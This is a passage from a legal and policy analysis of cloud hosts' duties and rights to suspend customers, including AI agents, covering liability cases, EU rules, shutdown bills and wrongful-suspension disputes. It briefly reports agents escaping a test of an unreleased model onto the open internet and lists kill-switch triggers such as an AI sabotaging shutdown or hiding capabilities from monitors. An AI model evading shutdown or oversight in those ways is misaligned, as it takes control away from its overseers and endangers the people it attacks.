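| Cox | Record companies had repeatedly flagged certain accounts | Sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but rarely terminated them | Not liable |
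| Twitter, now X | A photographer had sent over 100 notices about his pictures | Nothing, according to the photographer | The photographer's claims can proceed |
| Virtual Systems | DISH, a television company, had sent over 500 notices | Nothing, according to DISH, and it had advertised "DMCA Ignored" hosting | $41.85 million default judgment |
| Virtualine | Authorities in three countries had complained | Helped the customer build another site, according to prosecutors | The FBI seized its domain |

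A company is most at risk when it does something extra for the wrongdoer. The test in *Taamneh* comes from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a man during a break-in. Linda Hamilton, who lived with the burglar, kept the accounts and typed the letters for selling what he stole. She was not there during the killing, but a federal appeals court held her liable for the death because she had knowingly helped run the criminal business. *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)*, on Eric Goldman's blog, concludes that a plaintiff would need to find some extraordinary or custom arrangement between an online service and the terrorists even to begin to show aiding and abetting.

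Virtualine allegedly made arrangements of this kind. It was a "bulletproof" host, meaning it attracted criminals by promising to ignore complaints. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, reports that it advertised on cybercrime forums for "all illegal/black hat activities" and boasted in June 2025 about how much abuse it had ignored. In January 2026, German, Canadian and Australian authorities, an American child-protection organisation and a victim's lawyer complained to it about a forum that sold sexual images of minors. According to the Justice Department, Virtualine then helped the forum's operators build another site for sharing illicit material.

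On 27 October 2026, the Justice Department announced the court-authorised seizure of virtualine.net. It did not name the company's operators or announce any charges, so the allegations have not been tested at trial. Seizing a domain takes down a host's website but does not necessarily stop its servers. The case offers little guidance for ordinary hosts, because prosecutors describe a company that sought out criminals. But it indicates what a host should never do for a customer whose agent is attacking others. Giving the agent a new network address after a complaint, or advising the customer how to get around a victim's block, would resemble Hamilton's bookkeeping much more than Cox's internet service.

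The consequences for an ordinary host that ignores a precise complaint are less clear. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes the photographer's case against Twitter, in which a Californian federal judge distinguished *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The judge had to assume that the photographer's account was true, so the outcome may change once the facts are fully examined. The ruling still suggests that a host with a working complaints process is safer than one that never replies.

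Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company, tried to use *Cox* to overturn the judgment against it, but Judge Rothstein, who had also decided the *Parler* injunction, refused. Van der Sar, in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*, explains that the judgment also rested on vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court had not addressed. In copyright law, a company is vicariously liable if it can control the infringement and profits directly from it. Cox had defeated this claim on appeal because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. Many hosts, by contrast, charge by the processor-hour, so they earn more the longer an attacking agent runs. This theory may apply only to copyright, though, because vicarious liability for other wrongs usually requires something like an employer's relationship with an employee.

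Virtual Systems' lawyer says that the hosting company lost its place in a Seattle data centre after DISH presented the court's injunction there. A victim who cannot persuade a host to act may therefore be able to go to the company that houses the host's machines, although this is likely to affect every other customer on them.

### European and English law

European law puts more pressure on a host that knows about a problem. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is protected from liability for information its customers store as long as it doesn't know of illegal activity or content. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts expeditiously to remove the material or disable access to it. A host facing a claim for damages can lose the protection merely by being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

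Losing the protection does not by itself make the host liable. The victim still has to show that the host is responsible under national law, which varies by country. Article 6 therefore gives the host a strong incentive to act but does not require it to evict the agent. Because the article covers stored information, it applies more clearly to an agent's attack tools than to the traffic the agent sends.

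A complaint can give a host actual knowledge under Article 6. Article 16 requires hosts to offer an electronic way to report illegal content, and a report gives actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A bank's report would probably meet this test if it identified a container and pointed to the bank's stolen customer records there, but a complaint that an address "looks suspicious" would not.

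Two other EU rules come closer to a duty to act. Under Article 18, a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities, but it does not have to stop the activity. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive (NIS2) requires most cloud companies to take proportionate measures against security risks to their systems, and to limit the impact of incidents on their customers and on "other services". A regulator could argue that this covers an outsider under attack from a hijacked container. That argument is harder to make when a customer orders the attack from a machine that is working normally, because the directive mainly concerns the security of the cloud company's own systems.

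English law is closer to *Taamneh*. In *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a person who assists a wrong is liable only if they share a common design with the wrongdoer and make more than a trivial contribution. Keeping a customer's server on after a complaint doesn't obviously show a common design. But an English court can order an innocent intermediary to help. In *Cartier v British Telecommunications* (2018), the same court held that trademark owners should pay internet providers' costs of complying with orders to block websites that sold counterfeit goods, because the providers had done nothing wrong. A court could use a similar order to stop an agent without finding the host at fault, though the victim would need time to get one.

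### Computing providers as gatekeepers

Other proposals would have computing companies help regulators before any harm occurs. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compared companies that rent out computing power to airlines and banks. Governments require airlines to verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding, and require banks to keep records and act against money laundering. Developers of the most advanced models often rent their machines, so Heim and colleagues thought cloud companies could check on those developers in a similar way.

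They proposed four roles for a provider: securing its systems, keeping records of computing use, verifying who its customers are and what they are doing, and in some cases enforcing the rules by restricting access. One of their examples of enforcement was disabling an AI system that showed uncontrollable activity, such as spreading like a computer worm. This was an early version of the argument that a host should evict a misbehaving agent on the public's behalf.

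The US government had already begun to use computing providers for part of this work. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. In January 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule, which would have let it exempt providers from the identity checks if they ran good enough programmes to detect and deter abuse. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The proposal kept part of its legal basis because it also rested on a 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

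The proposals in *Governing Through the Cloud* focused on training and running the largest models, which need huge numbers of specialised chips. The container in the July attack was a small, ordinary program, and the models ran elsewhere. A system designed to flag customers using $100 million worth of computing power would not have flagged it.

### SB 1047's shutdown rule

In 2024, California's legislature tried to require operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down customers' AI workloads. Section 22604 of its bill, SB 1047, would have applied whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, which generally meant one that cost more than $100 million to train. The operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it planned to train such a model, keep records, and be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of any resources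 the customer was using to train or operate models.

The section required operators to be able to shut a customer down but did not specify when they had to do it. An operator with that ability could have watched a model cause serious harm without intervening and still complied with the section. Other parts of the bill placed the main safety duties on developers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. This objection is especially strong for hosts, because an agent can do a lot of damage from a cheap machine. SB 53, the narrower law California passed the following year, has no equivalent shutdown rule for computing operators.

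### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main current proposal in Congress is H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes it as a bill for "developers of the most powerful AI systems". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines its scope more widely, covering a company that operates either a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power or a product incorporating one. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

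A large cloud company could meet this definition, and so be covered by the bill, when it sells access to a powerful model as a service. It would not meet the definition merely by renting out a machine that runs a customer's agent, because it would not then be making the model available to anyone.

The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated responses, including throttling, disabling one capability, suspension, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk that a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure.

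The department could order a company to act after any of four kinds of incident:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

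The bill sets a minimum level of harm only for unintended conduct, not for other triggers such as pursuing an unintended goal. Read literally, it could allow the emergency power to be used against an agent whose unintended goal was harmless. Any order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which should prevent the most extreme responses to trivial incidents. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, so the bill favours suspension over deletion. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

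It is unclear whether any of these provisions would have applied to the attack that prompted the bill. The definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July breach began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department might argue that the agents left structured testing when they escaped onto the open internet, but it would also have to show that the bill, which covers systems that a company offers to others, applies to an unreleased model.

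In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post in the Democratic majority.

### Perez's survey and proposals

Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. He finds that US state AI laws impose duties such as reporting and disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a running system. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but he thinks the Act leaves open who may use it and who is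 accountable if nobody does.

He also studied reports of harm from AI. He kept 1,213 incidents for analysis, which two language models from different companies classified, and in roughly 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. That percentage probably overstates how often systems go unstopped, because people rarely report a system that somebody halted in time. His comparison between types of harm may be more useful. Systems that caused informational, economic and societal harms went unstopped mostly because legal authority was missing, while for agents the technical ability to stop them was more often missing.

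Perez therefore proposes that someone be required to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where a halt is possible. He would also create an emergency authority to order interruptions "at the infrastructure layer", which includes hosts' machines, and give regulators and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence that a stop depends on. He also wants fallback arrangements, because some stops will still fail.

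An emergency authority can act only on what it knows, and early in the July attack a government agency would probably have known even less than OpenAI and Hugging Face did. A standing duty on hosts might have worked faster, if the host had noticed the intruder. The emergency authority would be more useful later in an attack, once officials had identified the agents and needed ten hosts to stop copies at the same time.

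### Would hosts evict too readily?

A host that faced a large penalty for leaving a harmful agent running, but none for stopping a harmless one, would have a reason to stop both. A security firm testing a client's systems or a researcher collecting web pages could lose an account after one mistaken complaint. Competitors might deliberately send false complaints. Hosts already make serious mistakes without a duty to act.

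Supporters can answer that the duty need not require eviction. Lawmakers could require a host to take reasonable steps once it has specific evidence of serious harm, such as isolating one container while it investigates. They could also protect a host that made a reasonable decision either way, so it would have less reason to treat every complaint as true. Cox was far readier to cut off subscribers who owed it money than those accused of piracy, which also suggests that providers can be very tolerant of misconduct when it is profitable.

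This answer seems good for clear emergencies but less convincing for ambiguous ones. Lawyers would argue for years about what counts as specific evidence, and in the meantime a cautious host would stop anything that might qualify. Ochoa considers losing internet access a disproportionate penalty for alleged copyright infringement and welcomes a result that protects subscribers from it. For a company, losing its servers over a disputed traffic log could be worse.

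Strict duties could also push bad customers towards worse hosts. After the EU imposed sanctions on Stark Industries, a host accused of supporting Russian cyber operations, another company took over its machines, according to investigators cited by Martin. The security firm Intel 471 found that disrupting bulletproof hosts had moved their customers to newer ones. A duty would still help with stray and intruding agents, whose operators did not choose the host for its tolerance.

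### Watching private workloads

A host that must stop harmful agents may feel it has to look for them. Heim and colleagues think providers can use information they mostly already have to learn a large workload's general type and how much computing power it uses. But learning more detail currently requires access to the customer's code and data. An agent that steals files slowly can produce the same billing records as one that sorts invoices. A broad duty to detect attacks would therefore push hosts towards reading customers' work, which interception and data protection laws restrict.

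Lawmakers have usually based a company's legal responsibility on what it knows, without requiring it to search. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act prohibits any general obligation to monitor, and American copyright law does not require a service to monitor its customers to qualify for legal protection. A similar duty for hosts of AI agents would leave ordinary workloads private.

The duty would also take effect late. In July, if it had depended on complaints, it would have started only after Hugging Face noticed the attack and traced its traffic to Modal. And if knowing about an attack creates liability, a host may avoid finding out. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act reduces this problem by letting hosts investigate in good faith without automatically losing their protection. Ochoa explains that American patent law treats a company as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is highly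 probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A similar rule for hosts would cover a host that disconnected its alarms but not one that had never installed any. Lawmakers could fill that gap by requiring alarms that measure only traffic, though those would miss many slow attacks.

### Orders from governments

A power to order shutdowns could also turn hosts into enforcers for whoever holds office. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but, as Perez recounts, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. After training a filter that blocked it, Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on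 1 July.

Opponents can point out how much damage one unexplained order did to users who had done nothing wrong. Supporters can cite the same episode, because the government stopped the models without any law designed for the purpose, whereas a statute could at least require evidence, reasons and access to a judge. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

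Courts also provide some protection against informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. That ruling would matter if an official threatened a host over a customer like Parler, but less so if the threat concerned an agent that was breaking into computers, since the First Amendment does not protect break-ins.

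The AI Kill Switch Act includes some of these safeguards. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The department would have to report the order to Congress. The bill gives these rights of appeal only to the company that received the order. A customer who lost a payroll agent because of a mistaken order would have to persuade the company to appeal or find another legal basis to sue.

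## How often hosts get it wrong, and who pays

Whichever view prevails, the host has to decide whether an agent is misbehaving. A broad right to suspend does little harm if hosts usually judge correctly, but a duty to evict could do great harm if they don't. Hosts have made similar decisions about spam, fraud and hijacked servers for decades, but the public record is patchy because hosts rarely publicise these decisions and the customers who do are mostly those who feel wronged.

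### How an abuse desk works

A case usually starts when a victim complains or software flags a suspicious pattern of use. *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?* (Leong, 2021) describes what happens next. Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, once ran an internet provider's abuse department and has spent 20 years reading hosting contracts.

By her account, a "fraud and abuse" department handles the case. It normally tells the customer what the violation is, what the host has done or will do by a certain deadline, and whom to contact. A customer who fixes the problem can usually keep using the service. If violations recur, some hosts move from warnings and limited measures to suspension or termination. She says AWS normally acts only against the machines involved in the violation.

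How a host responds to a violation depends heavily on the customer's contract. A host knows little about someone who signed up by clicking "accept", and may assume that they are a fraudster until proven otherwise. These customers face quicker and harsher enforcement, much of it automatic, although a history of large bills may raise the threshold at which the software acts. If a customer has negotiated its contract, the host tends to assume that the violation was unintentional, for example because an intruder took over a machine, and offers help. It often exempts these customers from automatic enforcement altogether. A host might therefore phone a bank about a burst of traffic from its agent, but shut down a two-person start-up for the same burst.

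Leong thinks hosts try hard to keep customers because they want the revenue. This is plausible for large accounts, but a host loses almost nothing by dropping a customer who pays $20 a month. Her view also rests on experience and private conversations, so outsiders can't check it against figures. In several of the best-known disputes, customers say they received no warning, no reasons or no useful appeal.

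### Suspensions that hosts reversed

| Customer | Why the host acted | Time without service | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raisup, 2019 | Software mistook its work for cryptocurrency mining | Most of two days | Restored, with an apology |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | EU sanctions against the company | About eight days | Restored after Nayara went to court |
| SSLMate, 2024 and 2025 | Google never explained | About three days in the last of three suspensions | Restored each time |
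| Antigravity users, 2026 | They ran outside agents through their subscriptions | Up to a month or more, by some users' accounts | Mass reinstatement |
| Railway, 2026 | An automatic sweep of suspicious accounts | About eight hours | Restored |

Raisup, a two-person AI company, ran its entire business on five virtual machines rented from DigitalOcean. It periodically used a script to make its data easier to process, according to The Register (2019). On 29 May 2019, software that looked for cryptocurrency mining, partly by measuring processor load, locked the account and powered down the machines. DigitalOcean's *An Update on Last Week's Customer Shutdown Incident* calls this a false positive. The mistake is understandable, since mining and ordinary data processing both keep processors busy. DigitalOcean then made things worse by locking the account a second time and telling Raisup that it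 had lost access permanently. The company looked again and restored everything only after Raisup's technical chief complained on Twitter.

An AI agent could easily set off the same alarm. It may do nothing for a week, then start forty tasks at once because a user asked it a hard question.

Even without misreading a signal, a host can evict a customer wrongly, or at least on very contestable grounds, by misjudging which country's law applies. Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft cut off its employees' email and other services. Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full and that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff. It moved its email to an Indian provider and petitioned the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services within days,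 and the court never had to decide who was right.

SSLMate, which manages security certificates for websites, had the most trouble finding out what it had done wrong. Its founder, Andrew Ayer, describes three suspensions in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025). In 2024 Google told him to write from the email address linked to the account, but its system rejected the message because the account was disabled. Google also asked for project numbers that he could see only by logging in. During the third suspension he appealed on a Friday, and on Sunday he received an automatic message extending the suspension to everything. Google restored his access on Monday, shortly after his complaint reached the front page of Hacker News, a technology forum, but never told him why it had suspended the account.

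In Ayer's account, one SSLMate customer's connection kept working through all three suspensions, although it used the same suspended project as the others. A suspension could presumably also fail to cut off a harmful connection, which should worry anyone relying on it to stop an attack.

### Railway's eight hours offline

Railway runs other companies' programs, partly on its own machines and partly on machines it rents from Google and AWS, so it is both a host and a customer. On 19 May 2026, Google suspended Railway's main account in an automatic action that affected many accounts, according to *Incident Report*, Railway's own description of the outage (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026).

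Railway identified the suspension at 22:19 UTC and had its account back by 22:29. But Google's systems had stopped its machines and cut off its disks, and restoring the account did not bring either back. The last disks returned at 23:54 and network traffic at about 01:30. Railway did not consider the outage contained until 06:14. Its machines outside Google had kept running, but the network used a directory on Google's machines to locate the programs on them. When saved copies of that directory expired, customers could not reach those programs either.

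Google quickly reversed its decision to suspend Railway, but most of the harm to Railway's customers came after the reversal. A host that thinks of suspension as easy to undo may overlook this harm. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for letting so much depend on one supplier.

The two companies disagree about whether Google gave warning. Railway says Google contacted no individual customers beforehand. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had found a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users of possible lockouts. Both could be right if Google warned the accounts it considered suspicious but missed Railway. Google has not publicly explained why it flagged Railway's account (InfoQ, 2026).

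TechRadar adds that Railway spends more than $10 million a year with Google. If an automatic sweep can catch a customer that large, Leong's description of gentler treatment for big spenders has important exceptions. Railway's size probably did help it afterwards, since it could contact its account manager within three minutes of finding the problem.

Recovering from a deletion can take far longer than recovering from a suspension. In 2024 Google accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 615,000 members. The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that its operators had left one setting blank, so the system was set to be deleted automatically after a fixed term. UniSuper's members could not log in for a week or more, even though the fund had backups, including some with another provider. Google was not enforcing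 any rule against UniSuper, but a host that deletes an agent by mistake could cause the same kind of loss, and a smaller customer might have no backup.

### Google's action against agents on Antigravity

In February 2026 Google acted against a large group of people for running AI agents in a way its terms did not allow. They had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to their subscriptions to Antigravity, Google's coding app, so that the agent could use Google's Gemini models.

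VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that Varun Mohan, a Google engineer, wrote of "malicious usage" that had badly slowed the service for others. He also acknowledged that some of the users had not known they were breaking the rules, and promised them a way to regain access. The word "malicious" therefore seems wrong for at least some of them. Their agents had attacked nobody, but were using more of a shared service than Google had meant to sell for the price.

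Google acted here mainly as a model provider, because many of the agents ran on users' own computers. But hosts also commonly act because of overload, and the dispute shows how hard it can be to establish basic facts afterwards. Some users said they had lost their entire Google accounts, while Google said it had cut off only Antigravity. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, one person described testing OpenClaw in a separate project and then finding every project frozen, along with all the backups. That user may have misunderstood the cause, or a different system at Google may have reacted to the same activity.

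Google later announced on the forum that it was automatically reinstating all affected accounts. Some users confirmed their accounts were back, for example in the thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, though another complained that the problem had lasted a month.

The fear of losing everything returned in November, when a developer called Noah lost a Google account while trying to verify his identity for Antigravity. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google restored the account within a day, called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed software that looks for hijacked accounts. Google added that anyone who misuses Gemini or Antigravity normally gets a warning and then loses access only to that service. This policy is sensible, and there would have been much less to complain about if Google had followed it in February.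 But Google describes it as a standard approach and does not promise to follow it, so customers could not enforce it.

Sharma points out that Noah had millions of readers and help from someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only an appeal form. Raisup and SSLMate also got their accounts back soon after their complaints spread online. An appeal that works mainly for people with an audience is a poor safeguard. It also makes the record misleading, because customers who don't attract attention seldom appear in it.

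### Customers that providers kept serving

Hosts also err by leaving harmful customers alone. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) summarises a paper by Hany Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan on 88 websites that carried AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. Over six weeks, the researchers collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and alerts, discarded 312 that were unrelated to deepfakes, and used public records to identify who served the rest.

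The dominant providers were Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton, all of which forbid illegal uses of their services. Cloudflare provided the most services, including hosting and content delivery. Google mainly supplied security certificates and advertising, Namecheap registered the domain names, and Proton ran mail servers.

The study shows that a ban in the terms does not remove such sites, but not that each company knew about them. Morgan said the researchers were not accusing the providers of knowingly helping. Google replied that it could not investigate without a list of the domains. WordPress replied that it is software, not a host. Farid disputed this because the related company WordPress.com hosts websites. The companies also had different amounts of control, since a host can take a site down, while a company that issued its security certificate can only make it harder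 to visit.

Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports a similar pattern for 85 sites that sell fake nude images and continued to benefit from mainstream infrastructure. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malicious software, offers an explanation in its criticism of Cloudflare: ignoring abuse makes financial sense in the short term, though it may damage the company later. Hosts can therefore be too harsh and too lenient at the same time. Software catches patterns such as high processor use within minutes, but a website full of illegal pictures may use little computing power and pay its bills on time.

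An agent that quietly steals passwords is more like the website than like Raisup's script.

### What the numbers leave out

No large cloud host appears to publish how often it suspends customers by mistake. In *What Is the Risk of Actually Losing Your Cloud Provider?* (2024), Leong puts the risk of sudden suspension or termination at "a very low degree of probability", but the public summary gives no figure. Even an exact figure would not reveal the error rate, because a host that suspends one customer in 10,000 could be wrong in almost none of those cases or in most of them.

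Detection software that sounds extremely accurate can still flag far more harmless containers than attacking ones. Suppose a host runs a million containers, 100 of which are attacking someone, and its software catches 99 of the 100. If the software also raises a false alarm for one in a thousand harmless containers, it flags about 1,000 of them. If the host suspends every flagged container, only about 9 percent of those it suspends will be attackers. A second check, by a person or by different software, matters most when real attacks are rare.

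Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act might eventually produce better evidence. It requires all but the smallest hosts to report each year on their content moderation, including indicators of the error rate of any automated tools. But a host could argue, as it could under Article 17, that shutting down a container because of its traffic is not content moderation.

The most detailed figures on stopping AI systems come from Perez's incident survey. He used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, with 1,480 incidents. He set 80 aside to develop his method. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400 using the same written instructions. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

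In 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, something stopped the system.

| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Platforms and cloud providers account for about one in seven stops, and they intervened in fewer than 3 percent of all the incidents. If the 34 include any social networks or app stores, the number for hosts alone is smaller. Many of the other incidents involved cars, robots or biased software that no cloud company could have judged from outside, so the low share doesn't mean that hosts ignored the remaining 97 percent.

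In the retained incidents, the two models agreed 80 percent of the time about what had stopped the system, but only 60 percent of the time about whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed five of them, so the models can both be wrong even when they agree. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agents, and his definition of an agent includes self-driving cars.

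The larger problem for judging hosts is that the database misses many successful stops and usually misses mistaken ones too. When a host wrongly shuts down a harmless agent, there is normally no harmful AI system to report, so Perez's figures can't show how often hosts intervene by mistake.

### Claims for wrongful eviction

A customer who sues over a mistaken suspension will usually start with breach of contract, and must show that the host acted outside its own terms. Under a clause like AWS's, the customer must show that the evidence did not reasonably point to an attack.

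If the host breached the contract, the customer can claim the losses that both sides could have foreseen. The rule comes from *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft. The English court refused to award the mill's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill would stand idle without the shaft. A modern host would find it harder to make that argument, since it knows that businesses depend on its machines. The customer must also take reasonable steps to limit its loss. A court might question whether the host should pay to rebuild data that the customer hadn't backed up elsewhere.

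The customer might also claim that the host interfered with the customer's contracts with its clients by stopping it from serving them. This claim is attractive because it is not a contract claim, but it requires intent. American courts also ask whether the interference was improper, and protecting a network from an apparent attack is usually a proper reason. In England, the House of Lords rejected a comparable claim in *OBG v Allan* (2007) against receivers who had taken over a company and dealt with its contracts in the honest but mistaken belief that a lender had validly appointed them. The receivers were not liable because they had not meant to make anyone break a contract or to harm the company by unlawful means. A host that honestly mistakes a customer's agent for an attacker seems to be in a similar position.

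A conversion claim is more promising if the host erased the customer's data or refused to return it. A customer in New York could rely on *Thyroff*, but an English customer would face the rule that data is not a physical thing. A short suspension is unlikely to count as conversion anywhere, since the claim requires serious interference with the owner's control.

In the EU, a customer may also claim compensation under Article 54 of the Digital Services Act for losses caused by a breach of the Act. But a host that had good grounds for suspending and failed only to explain them can argue that the failure caused no loss. The customer would need to show, for example, that it could have cleared up the misunderstanding on the first day if it had known what the host suspected.

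### Getting back online through a court

Most customers would rather have their service back than win damages three years later. *Parler* shows how hard it can be to get an injunction when the breach is undisputed. A customer with logs disproving the alleged attack would have a better case on the merits.

A customer seeking an injunction would still have to explain why money could not repair the harm, and a clause limiting the host's liability can help it do so. In *AB v CD* (2014), the owner of an online platform tried to end a company's licence to market it. The contract excluded lost profits and capped damages. The English Court of Appeal granted an injunction until arbitrators could decide the dispute, reasoning that damages were an inadequate remedy if the contract prevented the company from recovering its real loss. A host that relies on a low cap may therefore find it harder to persuade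 an English court that damages would be enough. American courts have been less willing to accept that a cap makes damages inadequate, since the customer agreed to it.

A judge will also worry about ordering a host to restart something dangerous. A customer could reduce that worry by asking for less than full restoration, such as access to its data or permission to run everything except the disputed agent.

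### Caps on liability

Damages rarely match the loss, because hosting contracts cap the total and exclude some losses altogether, typically lost profits, lost customers and lost data. AWS and Google have long used a standard cap equal to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and AWS counts only payments for the services that gave rise to the claim.

Suppose a company pays a host $4,000 a month to run agents that book appointments for dental clinics. The agents make thousands of connections on the first Monday of the month. The host's software wrongly flags the traffic as an attack, and the host suspends the account for three days without checking logs that would have shown the cause of the traffic.

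| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Emergency move to another host | $30,000 |
| Compensation paid to clinics | $100,000 |
| Profits lost during the outage | $70,000 |
| Future profits from a clinic chain that left | $400,000 |
| **Total** | **$600,000** |

If a court decides that the host's mistake was reasonable, the company gets nothing. If the court finds a breach, the exclusion of lost profits removes $470,000. The host would dispute the clinics' compensation, which is part of the remaining $130,000, as an indirect loss. Even if the company wins that argument, the cap reduces its award to 12 times $4,000, or $48,000. The company recovers 8 percent of its loss and bears the other $552,000, plus its legal fees.

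AWS's standard terms have also excluded liability for downtime, apart from credits under its uptime guarantees. Those credits would come to at most one month's bill, and the guarantees normally exclude suspensions that the contract permits. Insurance might cover part of the loss, but cyber policies commonly pay for a supplier's outage only after a waiting period, often of 8 to 12 hours, so an outage as short as Railway's might not qualify.

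Hosts have a reasonable argument for caps. A company that charges $4,000 a month can't insure every customer's business or know which container supports a $10 million contract. Without a cap, it would have to raise prices for everyone or hesitate before stopping real attacks. The customer knows what an outage would cost and can keep a second system ready. But a cap this low gives the host little financial reason to check its alarms carefully. After *Taamneh* and *Cox*, the host may also pay nothing for ignoring an attack, so the law does little to encourage accuracy in either direction. Concern for reputation may encourage it more, at least where mistakes become public.

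Under California law, a contract cannot limit damages for wilfully causing injury, though it can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025). The dental company would therefore want to prove a deliberate wrong, such as conversion, which is difficult if the host sincerely thought it was under attack. New York courts also refuse to enforce caps on damages for gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), the state's highest court applied that rule to a company that ignored fire alarm signals from a building because its dispatcher had misunderstood a phone call. A host that ignores repeated proof of a customer's innocence might be grossly negligent, but one careless review probably would not be enough.

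In England, the reasonableness test for standard terms applies to liability caps as well as suspension clauses. The EU's Data Act treats a data-related term that one party imposes on another as unfair if it excludes or limits the imposing party's liability for intentional acts or gross negligence.

### Section 230(c)(2)

An American host may also claim immunity under Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act, which protects an online service from liability for acting voluntarily and in good faith to restrict access to "material" it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

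Congress was thinking mainly about pornography, so it is doubtful that the statute covers a misbehaving agent. A host that blocks stolen passwords or attack scripts can fairly naturally be said to restrict material, and courts have applied the law to some technical cases. In *e360Insight v. Comcast* (2008), a federal judge in Illinois held that the statute protected an internet provider that blocked emails it considered spam. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied a neighbouring provision, which protects companies that supply filtering tools, to security software that blocked advertising programs.

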